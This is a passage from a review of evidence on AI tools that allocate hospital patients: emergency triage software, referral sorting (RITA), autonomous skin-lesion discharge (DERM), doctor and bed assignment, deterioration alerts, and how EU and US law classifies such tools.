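*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), a single-author study, reports by far the largest benefit. It covers 18,000 adults seen over 23 days in October and November 2024 at a state hospital in Istanbul that receives about 3,000 emergency visits a day. Nurses triaged 6,000 patients with the Emergency Severity Index, 6,000 with the Manchester system and 6,000 with Infermedica, commercial software that recommends an urgency based on answers to questions about symptoms.

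Infermedica had the best results on every measure. The average wait for a doctor was 15 minutes, compared with 25 for the index and 35 for Manchester. Complications occurred in 4.4% of patients with Infermedica, 7.2% with the index and 10.3% with Manchester. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester (odds ratio 0.39, confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). If that were right, changing the triage software would save more lives than most drugs, so the result is worth checking against the rest of the article.

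The width of the interval gives a rough idea of how many people died. For two groups of 6,000 with *a* and *b* deaths, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{6000-a}+\frac{1}{6000-b}}$$

The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.098. With an odds ratio of 0.39, this requires roughly 150 deaths in the Infermedica group and 370 in the Manchester group, so about 6% of the Manchester patients would have died before leaving the emergency department. In the Maastricht trial, 6.9% of patients died, but that was over 31 days, and their median age was 69. The Istanbul study excluded everyone with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for lifesaving treatment.

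Other details of the article are also hard to fit together:

- Boğa describes the patients as randomised but also calls the study observational and says that it can't establish cause.
- The study excluded people who visited more than once during the 23 days. A nurse can't know at triage whether a patient will come back next week, so at least part of the selection must have happened later.
- A common definition based on vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnosis sorted patients in all three groups by risk. Random assignment should have made the groups similar, but 20.0% of the Manchester patients were in the highest-risk category and only 9.9% of the Infermedica patients. That category includes people with severely abnormal vital signs, whom the study had excluded.
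- Reviewers checked 300 charts per group for triage errors, but the table of results gives errors out of 6,000. The Infermedica error rate of 0.93% would be 2.8 charts out of 300.
- The satisfaction table gives 6,000 patients per group, although 12,800 of the 18,000 (71%) answered the survey.
- Infermedica's satisfaction scores ran from 8 to 10, with a mean of 9.0 and a standard deviation of 0.82. Equal numbers of 8s, 9s and 10s would give exactly that. The other two groups have nearly the same spread, one and two points lower.
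- The ethics committee's approval is dated June 3, 2025, seven months after data collection ended. The committee waived consent on the grounds that the study used routine data and involved no intervention beyond standard care. The hospital's standard triage was a three-colour system, which was not one of the three systems compared.

Some of these points may have simple explanations, such as a mislabelled table or a missing paragraph about the sampling. Boğa reports no financial ties to the companies, urges caution about the results and suggests that staff enthusiasm for a new system may have contributed. The article alone isn't enough to establish what happened, so a hospital shouldn't count the 0.39 as evidence that AI triage saves lives until someone publishes the patient-level data or repeats the study elsewhere.

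The waiting times in this study would be hard to interpret even if it had no other flaws, because all three groups apparently waited for the same doctors. If one triage method is faster, its patients join the queue sooner and get ahead of the others, so part of their shorter wait comes from making other patients wait longer. That part of the benefit disappears when the whole department switches to the faster method. The Swedish trial avoided this problem by randomising the whole decision, including every patient competing for the ambulance.

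### Outcomes nobody has measured

None of these studies reliably shows whether AI triage prevents deaths or lasting injury. The Swedish trial measured how ill the chosen patient was when the ambulance arrived, which is a good test of the decision, but it didn't measure whether the decision improved the patient's outcome. The Yale study measured patients' places in the queue and how long they stayed. Seeing a doctor four minutes sooner might matter a great deal for a critically ill patient with a severe allergic reaction and not at all for one with a slow infection.

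When an AI tool moves a breathless woman up to level 2, patients at level 3 wait longer, and a few of them are sicker than they look. No one has tracked what happens to these patients. A study that counts only the patients the tool moved up will miss any harm to those who waited longer. It would be more useful to count everyone who deteriorated in the waiting room, whatever their triage level.

In all of these trials, a nurse, doctor or dispatcher made the decision. No trial included a group in which the tool decided alone, so the trials provide no evidence on automatic allocation or on the value of the clinician's check. None of them tested a large language model, although most recent tests on past records did.

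A health system with several emergency departments could fill some of these gaps while introducing a tool it had already decided to buy. It could launch the tool in one department at a time, in random order, several months apart. During the rollout, it could compare departments with and without the tool in the same season. Detecting an effect on deaths would take many departments because deaths are rare, but deterioration before a doctor's first assessment is more common, and hospitals could record it from the start.

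## Allocating patients to specialties, doctors and wards

An acuity level determines how soon a patient sees a doctor. The breathless woman with diabetes still has to be assigned a specialty, a doctor and a bed. Researchers have studied these later decisions much less than triage, and errors in them can take longer to notice. If a nurse puts her at level 4 by mistake, someone may see her getting worse in the waiting room, but if software sends a referral letter to the wrong list, the mistake may go unnoticed until the appointment, weeks or months later.

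### From a referral letter to a specialty and a priority

In Britain, most outpatients reach a hospital specialist through a letter from a general practitioner (GP). A clinician reads the letter and decides what to do (offer a clinic appointment, order a test or send advice to the GP) and how soon. Software for this task is a classifier trained on old letters and the decisions specialists made about them. For a new letter, it assigns a probability to each combination of action and urgency.

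NHS England's *Using intelligent automation to improve the triage and referral management pathway* describes RITA, a referral triage system at NHS Lothian in Scotland, which gets 16,000 new gastroenterology referrals a year. Consultants at its Edinburgh hospital triaged 30 to 40 of them a day, which took two to three hours at four to five minutes each. RITA was trained on 12,000 past referrals. For each new letter, it predicts an urgency and an action, such as an urgent endoscopy. If the referral meets the automation criteria, RITA enters the decision in the hospital's records and triggers the next step, such as booking, without a clinician.

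NHS Lothian and its partner Deloitte introduced RITA in stages. From January 2019 it ran alongside the clinicians, and its decisions had no effect, so the team could compare them with the clinicians' decisions. In January 2020 it went live for two low-risk groups of patients, and clinicians reviewed each automated referral after RITA had decided. It has since automatically handled 40% to 50% of urgent referrals for suspected cancer, which NHS England estimates has shortened the wait for treatment by one to three days.

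The case study doesn't report how many patients with cancer RITA gave too low a priority. It reports only that RITA performed in line with the clinicians on the automated cases, which is a weak standard because a check of past referrals had found that the clinicians' own decisions varied significantly. It also doesn't separate decisions that kept a referral urgent from those that made it less urgent. Sending someone straight to an urgent endoscopy risks little more than an unnecessary test, but moving a patient with cancer to the routine list could be disastrous, since routine waits in the specialty reached 52 weeks.

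A hospital that copies this approach should count the downgraded referrals separately and check a year later which of those patients turned out to have cancer. This check needs many patients, because even if none of 1,000 patients moved to the routine list had cancer, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.4%.

### Chatbots at the hospital's front desk

In China, many patients skip primary care and go directly to a large hospital, where reception staff answer their questions. *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that answers these questions. Patients mostly talked to the chatbot, and a nurse immediately reviewed or changed any answer the software flagged as uncertain. According to *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, the analysis covered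 2,164 patients. Mean satisfaction was 3.91 with the chatbot and nurse together and 3.39 with nurses alone. Patients had to repeat a question in 3.2% of cases with the chatbot and nurse, compared with 14.4% with nurses alone.

The safety ratings of the answers did not differ significantly between the groups. But reviewers later found 40 uncertain or potentially harmful chatbot answers in the conversations, and the software had failed to flag six of them. With so few answers, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. No nurse checked those six, so this is again the problem of confident errors. The same 20 nurses worked in both arms, switching every four hours, and the analysis apparently treated every patient as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

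*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave a chatbot a larger role. The chatbot, PreA, asks a patient about symptoms and history for about three and a half minutes, then generates a referral report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial randomised patients at two hospitals in western China, and the analysis included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. All of the patients were already on their way to a particular specialist, so PreA didn't choose the specialty, and the trial tested what happens after that choice.

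Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when doctors had PreA's report and 4.41 minutes when they didn't, a reduction of 28.7%. Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with 4 seconds for the control group's report, so they saved about 65 seconds per patient after accounting for the extra reading time. They rated PreA's reports at 3.69 out of 5 for coordinating care and the control reports at 1.73, but the control reports were easy to beat because they contained only the patient's age and sex.

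Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can operate autonomously, because patients who used it alone did as well as those who had a member of staff with them. The staff member helped with the app but didn't check the medical content, so the comparison shows that patients can use the chatbot without help, but not whether a clinician needs to check its reports.

They also tested for automation bias by checking whether a classifier could tell the notes of doctors who had seen PreA's reports from those of doctors who hadn't. It couldn't, and the paper treats this as compelling evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. That claim is too strong, because reports that misled doctors about one patient in 50 would hardly change the average note.

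A better check would include only the cases where the report was wrong. More than a quarter of the doctors' notes also had no diagnosis to compare with PreA's.

The trial's main outcomes were times and ratings, and it didn't track missed diagnoses or later harm. A test before the trial showed that training on local consultations can make a model's diagnoses worse. The team trained a second version of PreA further on 515 recorded local consultations and tested both versions on 300 virtual patients. Experts rated the original's diagnoses at 4.67 out of 5 and the retrained version's at 2.47. The retrained version reproduced habits from rushed clinics and gave no diagnosis in 30% of the cases.

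### A system that discharges patients by itself

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, goes further than any other system described here because it can allocate patients automatically, discharging them without a specialist looking at the case.

NICE, which advises the English health service on which treatments and devices to use, describes in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) how the AI tool DERM triages patients with suspected skin cancer. A GP refers the patient urgently, and staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM assigns the lesion to one of several types, choosing the most serious if the lesion has features of more than one. If the result is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and gets the result with advice on what to watch for. If the result is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist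 reviews the images and decides what to do.

NICE allowed the health service to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence, on these conditions:

- A health professional must review the result for anyone with black or brown skin.
- DERM's accuracy needs regular monitoring.
- Services should add other protections where necessary, such as a professional's review for more patients.
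- The company must confirm every year that it is gathering the evidence, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if it isn't.

NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left these recommendations unchanged. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients must give informed consent. It also says a hospital should consider starting with a second reading by a clinician, then moving to autonomous use once it is confident in its local practice.

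The condition about skin colour reflects a lack of data. One of the main studies had no participants with black skin, and in another they made up 1%. The company's own data showed no missed cancers in people with black or brown skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small to rely on.

DERM is about as sensitive as dermatologists. In one study, its sensitivity was 94.0%, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists working from images. In another, it was 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patient. Neither study was designed to prove equivalence. DERM's specificity varied much more, from 73.3% in the first study to 45.0% in the second, where the dermatologists reached 77.4%. At the lower specificity, DERM would save far fewer appointments.

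About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, so 1,000 referrals would include about 60 cancers. At 95% sensitivity, DERM would miss three of them. NICE's assessors estimated that a second reading by a clinician could raise sensitivity to about 98%, which would reduce the missed cancers to one. To find the other two, the clinician would have to review every lesion DERM had classified as benign, about 430 to 690 depending on which specificity applies. Skin Analytics charges £17 for each second reading, so finding each extra cancer would cost roughly £4,000 to £6,500, excluding any extra appointments.

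Having a second reader check DERM's discharges would create many extra appointments. At two hospital trusts, the second reader overturned 40% to 50% of these discharges. Most of those patients presumably had no cancer, so the second reading protects a few people but uses up much of the time DERM was meant to save.

### The cancers DERM called benign

The best independent study of these discharges comes from Greater Manchester, where Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at their hospital trust, starting in November 2024 (*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*). The trust did not let DERM discharge anyone on its own. A dermatologist reviewed 519 of the results remotely, 208 of them because DERM couldn't use the image.

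The reviewer agreed to discharge 231 of the other 311 and sent the remaining 80 to a clinic. Four of the 80 had cancer in a lesion that DERM had classified as benign. One was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely do. The review therefore found one cancer for every 20 extra appointments.

Four in 311 is 1.3%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 3.3%. The count could also be too low, because the 231 discharged patients had no biopsy. Three more patients had cancers, including an invasive melanoma, that DERM had labelled as a common pre-cancerous condition. All three saw a dermatologist, but Earnshaw and colleagues point out that they might have waited longer at a hospital that gives this label low priority.

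In the study, DERM also had a higher sensitivity than the dermatologists (95.3% against 88.5%), but a lower specificity (21% against 61%). These figures cover only lesions that were biopsied, which makes the sensitivity comparison unfair to the dermatologists. If a dermatologist listed something harmless as the most likely diagnosis but was worried enough to order a biopsy, and the biopsy found cancer, the dermatologist was counted as having missed it.

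DERM is spreading quickly despite these open questions. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that it is going live in all 18 trusts in a region of 9 million people, in addition to the 25 trusts that already used it. The company says its own monitoring shows that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and rules out cancer correctly 99.5% of the time. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a poster by the company's staff, gives sensitivities between 94.6% and 98.1% for different kinds of lesion.

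The 99.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because 94% of urgent referrals aren't cancer and discharging everyone unseen would be right 94% of the time. Skin Analytics expects the rollout to free about 27,000 appointments a year. If each of those is a patient whom DERM discharges, an error rate of 0.5% would send about 135 people a year home with a cancer. Dermatologists would have missed some of these too, so the number of extra misses would be lower than 135. Hospitals need that number most, but nobody has published it.

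### Which doctor takes the patient

Once a patient is on a ward, a particular doctor has to take responsibility for her. In many US hospitals this is a hospitalist, a doctor who treats only inpatients. Traditionally a senior doctor divides up the patients each morning with a spreadsheet or a whiteboard, which can take two hours or more.

Software can allocate patients to doctors by giving each possible pairing a penalty and looking for the set of pairings with the lowest total. The penalty usually reflects how many patients the doctor already has and how ill they are, whether the doctor knows the patient, and how far apart the doctor's wards are.

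Suppose two doctors could take the breathless woman. Dr A has 14 patients, treated her last month and works mainly on another floor. Dr B has 11 patients, works on her ward and has never met her. The hospital gives each doctor one point per patient, adds two if the doctor works mainly on another floor, subtracts four if the doctor knows the woman, and chooses the doctor with the lowest score. Dr A scores 14 + 2 − 4 = 12 and Dr B scores 11, so Dr B takes her. If knowing her were worth six points, Dr A would score 10 and take her instead.

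The allocation depends on how much weight somebody chose to give workload, and there is little evidence on what that weight should be. Elliott, Young and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Hospitalist Workload on the Quality and Efficiency of Care*, studied 20,241 admissions in one US health system. Patients of busier doctors stayed longer and cost more to treat, but they found no link between workload and deaths or readmissions. That is some reason not to let workload override everything else. Software that evens out doctors' lists every morning also creates handovers, in which information can be lost.

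Most of the published benefits are time savings. Northwell Health in New York reportedly cut the morning assignment from two and a half hours to about 30 minutes with software from Medaptus. Enthusiasts also credit automated assignment with better continuity, less burnout and fewer medical errors, but they offer no controlled comparison. No study seems to have measured whether automated assignment harms or protects patients.

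A hospital could fairly easily run a randomised trial of allocation software. It could toss a coin each week to decide whether the software or the senior doctor makes the patient lists, and count handovers, emergency calls and unplanned transfers to intensive care. The senior doctor should always be able to change the software's list, and the hospital should record each change and the reason for it.

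### What the wrong ward does to a patient

When a specialty's own beds are full, its patients go wherever there is space, and hospitals call them outliers. A patient with pneumonia may end up on a surgical ward, where the nurses are less used to her illness and her doctors see her last on their rounds.

Outliers seem to fare worse. In *Do outlier inpatients experience more emergency calls in hospital?*, Santamaria, Tobin and colleagues (2014) examined 58,158 admissions to a Melbourne hospital. About a fifth of the patients spent time away from their specialty's ward, and after adjustment these patients had 53% more emergency calls than the others.

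It's hard to say how much of this the ward caused, because outliers differ from other patients in ways that bias the figures in both directions. Bed managers often choose the most stable patients to move, which makes outlying look safer than it is. But outliers tend to arrive when the whole hospital is overcrowded, which is bad for all patients and makes outlying look more dangerous than it is. Patients who stay longer also have more chances both to be moved and to deteriorate, which has the same effect.

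In *Capacity Pooling in Hospitals*, Song, Tucker and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the effect of the ward from the effect of the patient's illness. They used differences in bed availability, which affect where a patient goes but have little to do with how ill that patient is. They found that placement on another specialty's ward lengthened the rest of the stay by 23% and raised the likelihood of readmission within 30 days by 13%. The method works only if a full ward doesn't harm patients in some other way, such as by overstretching their doctors, which is difficult to rule out. Still, the result makes it more likely that the ward itself contributes to the worse outcomes.

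### Forecasting beds and choosing one

To allocate beds well, a hospital needs a forecast of who will need one soon and a rule for using that forecast. Suppose it has two free beds, one with a heart monitor and one without. The patient waiting now would be slightly better off with the monitor, so putting her in the other bed carries a penalty of 1. There is also a 60% chance that someone who needs the monitor will arrive within two hours, and putting that person in the ordinary bed carries a penalty of 10.

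A greedy rule gives each patient the best bed available. It puts the first patient in the monitored bed, for an expected penalty of 0.6 × 10 = 6. A look-ahead rule puts her in the ordinary bed and keeps the monitored bed free, for a penalty of 1. Looking ahead is better whenever the chance of the second patient arriving is above 10%. If the forecast is 60% but the true chance is 5%, the greedy rule is better, so the forecast has to be calibrated.

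NHS England's *Improving hospital bed allocation using AI* describes a 14-week project at Kettering General Hospital in England that explored both rules. The team built a virtual hospital from five years of admission records and used a Bayesian model to forecast how many patients of each kind would arrive. To look ahead, it used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible versions of the next few hours and picks the bed with the best average result. The team also considered reinforcement learning, in which software learns a strategy by trial and error in the simulation, but did not develop it in the time available.

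The version that staff could try used the greedy rule, because it needed the least computing power and its suggestions could be explained. The project was a proof of concept that made suggestions to a human team. The case study gives no figures for either rule's performance or for patient outcomes. According to the case study, the real job is harder than the simulation because the hospital had no central record of where patients were in their stay, and staff would have to enter changes to ward layouts and added beds by hand.

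Forecasting how many beds will be needed is more advanced than allocating patients. University College London Hospitals produces live forecasts for its bed managers by adding up each emergency patient's probability of admission, the same kind of prediction that the Mount Sinai model makes. If ten patients in the department each have a 50% chance of admission and 20 each have a 10% chance, the hospital should expect to need seven beds on average, and usually between three and 11. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) found that the forecasts were off by 4.0 admissions on average, compared with 6.5 for a simpler benchmark.

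Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut uses a tool to predict which patients will soon be ready to leave. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers in seven hospitals used the predictions in their daily reviews, and that the average stay fell by 0.67 days after they adopted the tool. This before-and-after comparison has the same weaknesses as the TriageGO study, and a shorter stay is an improvement only if patients don't have to return to hospital.

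In both places, people still choose the bed and decide on discharge. No study seems to have tested whether AI bed allocation reduces the number of outliers or the harm they suffer.

### When a score leads to a higher level of care

The evidence is much stronger for the decision to give a patient more intensive care. For years, hospitals have used deterioration scores, which recalculate each ward patient's risk as new measurements come in and alert staff when it passes a threshold. If the woman with diabetes goes to an ordinary ward and her breathing gets worse overnight, the score might prompt a nurse to check on her an hour sooner.

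The largest early study was *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), by Escobar, Liu and colleagues. Nineteen hospitals in northern California introduced a score for the risk of deterioration, one after another, between 2016 and 2019. When a patient's score reached a threshold, a nurse at a remote centre reviewed the record and contacted the hospital's rapid-response team if necessary. Among patients who reached the threshold, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was in use than where it hadn't yet started. Later patients were more likely to be in the group with the system, so general improvements in care could explain part of the difference.

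In *Clinical evaluation of a machine learning–based early warning system for patient deterioration*, Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) studied a Toronto hospital that sent alerts to the doctors and nurses of its general medicine unit. They used three specialist units without the alerts as a comparison group. Deaths, not counting patients in palliative care, fell from 2.1% to 1.6% in the general medicine unit and from 2.1% to 1.9% in the specialist units. After allowing for that background trend, the estimated reduction was 21%, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 50% reduction to a 24% increase.

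*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups are nearly the same, but only scores above the threshold trigger an alert to the nurse and doctor. The alert was associated with a rate of emergencies 10.4 percentage points lower (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1), where emergencies were rapid-response calls, transfers to intensive care or cardiac arrests. This result applies only to patients near the threshold, who aren't the sickest.

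In a 2025 randomised trial, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues assigned 74 hospital units to use a score called CONCERN or to continue as usual. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. CONCERN draws on nurses' behaviour, such as whether they check a patient more often than the routine requires, because nurses often become worried before the vital signs change. In the units using CONCERN, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower (interval 22% to 47%), and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more frequent.

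That combination makes sense if the score got sick patients to intensive care sooner. It also shows why a hospital shouldn't count transfers as failures, as Gallo and colleagues' composite does. A reduction in deaths of more than a third is surprisingly large for a score on a screen, so another trial would be valuable.

In all four studies the score prompted a clinician, who decided whether to move the patient. The results therefore support using scores together with clinicians who respond to them, and wouldn't apply to software that assigned intensive care beds by itself.

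### The evidence for each decision

| Decision | Strongest study design | Outcome measured | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering patients at reception | Randomised trial, 2,164 patients (Wan and colleagues) | Satisfaction, repeated questions, rated safety of answers | Six of 40 risky answers went unflagged |
| Preparing a specialist's consultation | Randomised trial, 2,069 patients (Tao and colleagues) | Consultation time, ratings by doctors and patients | No count of missed diagnoses |
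| Sorting gastroenterology referrals | Parallel run, then a live pilot (RITA) | Agreement with clinicians, share automated | No missed-cancer figures |
| Discharging patients with skin lesions | Comparison with dermatologists (DERM) | Sensitivity and specificity | Misses about 3% to 6% of cancers; four cancers among 311 results reviewed at one trust |
| Assigning a hospital doctor | Reported before-and-after figures | Time spent making the list | None |
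| Choosing a ward bed | Simulation; before-and-after study of discharge predictions | Forecast error, length of stay | None for AI allocation |
| Raising the level of care | Randomised trial of 74 units (Rossetti and colleagues) | Deaths, transfers to intensive care | 36% lower risk of death, with clinicians deciding |

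## Meeting the law and writing the safety case

The laws a hospital must follow depend mostly on what its allocation tool is for. The same model can count as office software when used for one task and as a medical device when used for another, even if its output is identical.

### When allocation software is a medical device

University College London Hospitals adds up emergency patients' chances of admission to forecast how many beds it will need. If the software shows only the total to a bed manager, it helps the hospital manage its beds. If it also showed a triage nurse that a breathless woman had a 50% chance of admission, and the nurse used that figure to decide who should be seen first, the hospital would be using a bed-planning estimate as an urgency score.

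In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease in individual patients. Software that only totals beds doesn't meet that test, but software that scores a patient's urgency usually does. In the US, Congress reached much the same result by excluding software for running a hospital, including software that handles admissions and appointments, from the definition of a device.

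A tool that picks a bed for each patient is harder to classify. If it uses only the patient's specialty and which beds are free, it is probably administrative. If it predicts who will need a heart monitor tonight, it is probably a medical device, because it is predicting the course of an illness.

| Tool | US | EU device law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of total beds needed | Administration | Not a device | Not listed as high-risk |
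| Urgency score for emergency patients | Device | Usually a device | High-risk |
| Alert that a ward patient is deteriorating | Device | Device | High-risk if device law requires an outside assessment |
| Assignment of inpatients to doctors | Administration | Not a device | High-risk if it uses doctors' behaviour or personal traits |

The last row is about the staff. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat software as high-risk if it assigns work based on people's behaviour, such as their response times or performance ratings. Software that assigns work by availability, required qualifications or distance falls outside the rule. The points system that chose between Dr A and Dr B used workload, location and whether the doctor knew the patient, so it would probably fall outside the rule too. If the hospital added points for how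 quickly each doctor discharges patients, the software would probably become high-risk.

Records of nurses' overrides raise a similar problem. According to the European Commission, the rules cover AI that rates staff performance but not AI that monitors staff purely for medical and safety reasons. A hospital should therefore keep its study of overrides separate from staff appraisals, which is also sensible if it wants nurses to override the tool when they should.

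### The EU's rule on emergency triage

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Annex III lists the uses the Act treats as high-risk. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* quotes point 5(d) of the annex, which includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

The Commission's draft guidelines interpret this broadly. The law firm Osborne Clarke's analysis, *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), explains that a tool that ranks emergency patients is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment, while tools for managing appointments are not. If a vendor builds a triage module into a larger hospital system, the whole system may become high-risk. Adding a clinician's review doesn't change the classification, because human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

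A tool that sorts referral letters might fall under the annex's point on eligibility for public services, even though it isn't emergency triage. In its examples for that point, the European Commission counts a system as high-risk even if a case handler takes the decision, because the system's preliminary assessment is a decisive step towards getting care. A public hospital in the EU that copied RITA should get legal advice on this. All of these interpretations come from a non-binding draft, and the consultation on it closed on July 23, 2026.

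For a high-risk system, the Act puts these duties on the maker:

- Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The maker must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether what remains is acceptable. It must also test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the maker must state in the instructions.
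- Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. It also requires the maker to help them stay aware of automation bias.

The hospital itself must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and tell patients that it uses the system to help make decisions about them. Before first using the system, a public hospital must also assess its effects on patients' fundamental rights.

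None of this requires the model's probabilities to be calibrated. A maker could set a minimum AUC in advance and pass its own test with an AUC of 0.85, even if patients with a predicted risk of 5% deteriorated 8% of the time. The Act also does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. A hospital that wants calibrated probabilities or a count of caught errors will have to write that into the contract.

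#### How the Act combines with device law

An urgency score that is also a medical device has to satisfy both laws. Under device law, a product's class depends on how much harm a wrong output could do. DERM is in class III, the highest. An independent organisation called a notified body must check any product above the lowest class before it goes on sale.

The maker needs only one assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, directs makers of such products to follow the device-law procedure, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which duties it will relax where device law already gives equal protection. A separate proposal to revise device law may change the classes for software.

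#### Which dates apply

The triage duties would have started on August 2, 2026. A few weeks before that, the Digital Omnibus postponed them, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates are now:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for uses listed in Annex III, including emergency triage |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for AI that is high-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product such as a medical device |
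| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The regulation gives no separate date for a triage tool that falls into both of the first two groups, so a hospital should plan for the earlier of those groups' dates.

The duties don't apply to a system already on the market before the deadline unless its design later changes significantly. Selling one copy before the deadline exempts later copies of the same model, so a vendor could sell an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 without meeting the duties. Systems for public authorities, which probably include many public hospitals, must comply by 2030, but a private hospital should ask for compliance in its contract.

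#### When the hospital becomes the maker

A hospital can take on the maker's duties without building anything. If it bought a bed forecast and used each patient's probability to rank the queue, it would turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one and become legally responsible for it. The same would apply if it prompted a general-purpose chatbot to assign acuity levels.

The original vendor would then have to hand over technical documents and explain the known ways the system fails. However, the European Parliament and Council exempted vendors who clearly prohibited customers from turning the system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignored such a term would still have all the duties, but the vendor would not have to give it the documents.

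The same regulation now allows a hospital, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias in a high-risk system. The hospital must show that other data would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it once the bias has been corrected. This gives European hospitals a clearer legal basis for checking whether a tool undertriages some ethnic groups, a problem Sax and colleagues found among nurses in California.

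### The FDA's four tests

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. A law of 2016 exempts some decision support, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version is dated January 29, 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it is. Software has to pass all four of these tests:

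1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from a measuring device.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

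An urgency tool at the triage desk can meet the first two criteria. One set of routine vital signs generally doesn't count as a pattern, but hourly pulse readings do, so the FDA treats a ward alert based on those readings as a device.

The third test used to be an obstacle for software that gives a single answer. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. A recommendation of "level 2" might qualify.

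Triage tools tend to fail the fourth test. The FDA doesn't accept that professionals can independently review advice for a critical, time-sensitive decision, because they are unlikely to have enough time. In the FDA's examples, software that recommends a care pathway can avoid enforcement if it is for chronic low back pain, but not if it is for acute back pain after an injury. Its examples of devices also include an alert for sepsis and an algorithm that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre.

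The FDA would generally regulate software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, but not software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. Cases between these two are quite uncertain. RISKINDEX could plausibly fall on either side, because it predicts death within 31 days but doctors would use it in an emergency department.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from another law firm, notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". A vendor could argue that most emergency patients can safely wait, but this argument is weak for an urgency score, which has to score everyone before anybody knows who can wait.

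Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects to the FDA's reasoning on the grounds that doctors often make urgent decisions and that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single source, a 2004 aerospace conference paper. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the mammogram and respiratory failure experiments support the general concern much better. They don't show that hurry makes the bias worse, which the FDA needs for its rule on time-critical decisions.

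Giving clinicians a real opportunity to review the advice can help exempt software from US medical device rules, but it does not affect whether a triage tool is high-risk under EU rules.

The FDA's advice on the fourth test is useful even for a tool that fails the test. The agency recommends that the maker describe in plain language which patients' data it used, how it validated the model, and for which groups the model is untested or unreliable. It also recommends that the screen show any missing or unexpected inputs for each patient. A hospital could add these items to its questions for vendors.

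### Deciding inside the hospital

The FDA regulates the maker of a tool, so US hospitals have to do much of the work of deciding whether the tool suits a particular department. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance on this. It covers seven areas: governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

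The guidance is voluntary. It gives a hospital a reasonable list of responsibilities to assign, but no figure for how well calibrated a triage tool should be or how many cases a nurse should see.

Some hospitals have built a single route for approving AI. *UChicago Medicine built a front door for every AI product* (Dyrda, 2026) describes an intake process that sorts every proposal by risk before anyone evaluates it. Sorting first makes sense because a committee that uses the same form for a letter-writing tool and an urgency score will spend too long on the first or too little on the second.

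For an urgency score, the hospital could require separate approval at each of these steps:

1. Write down the intended use and the legal classification, including uses that the hospital forbids.
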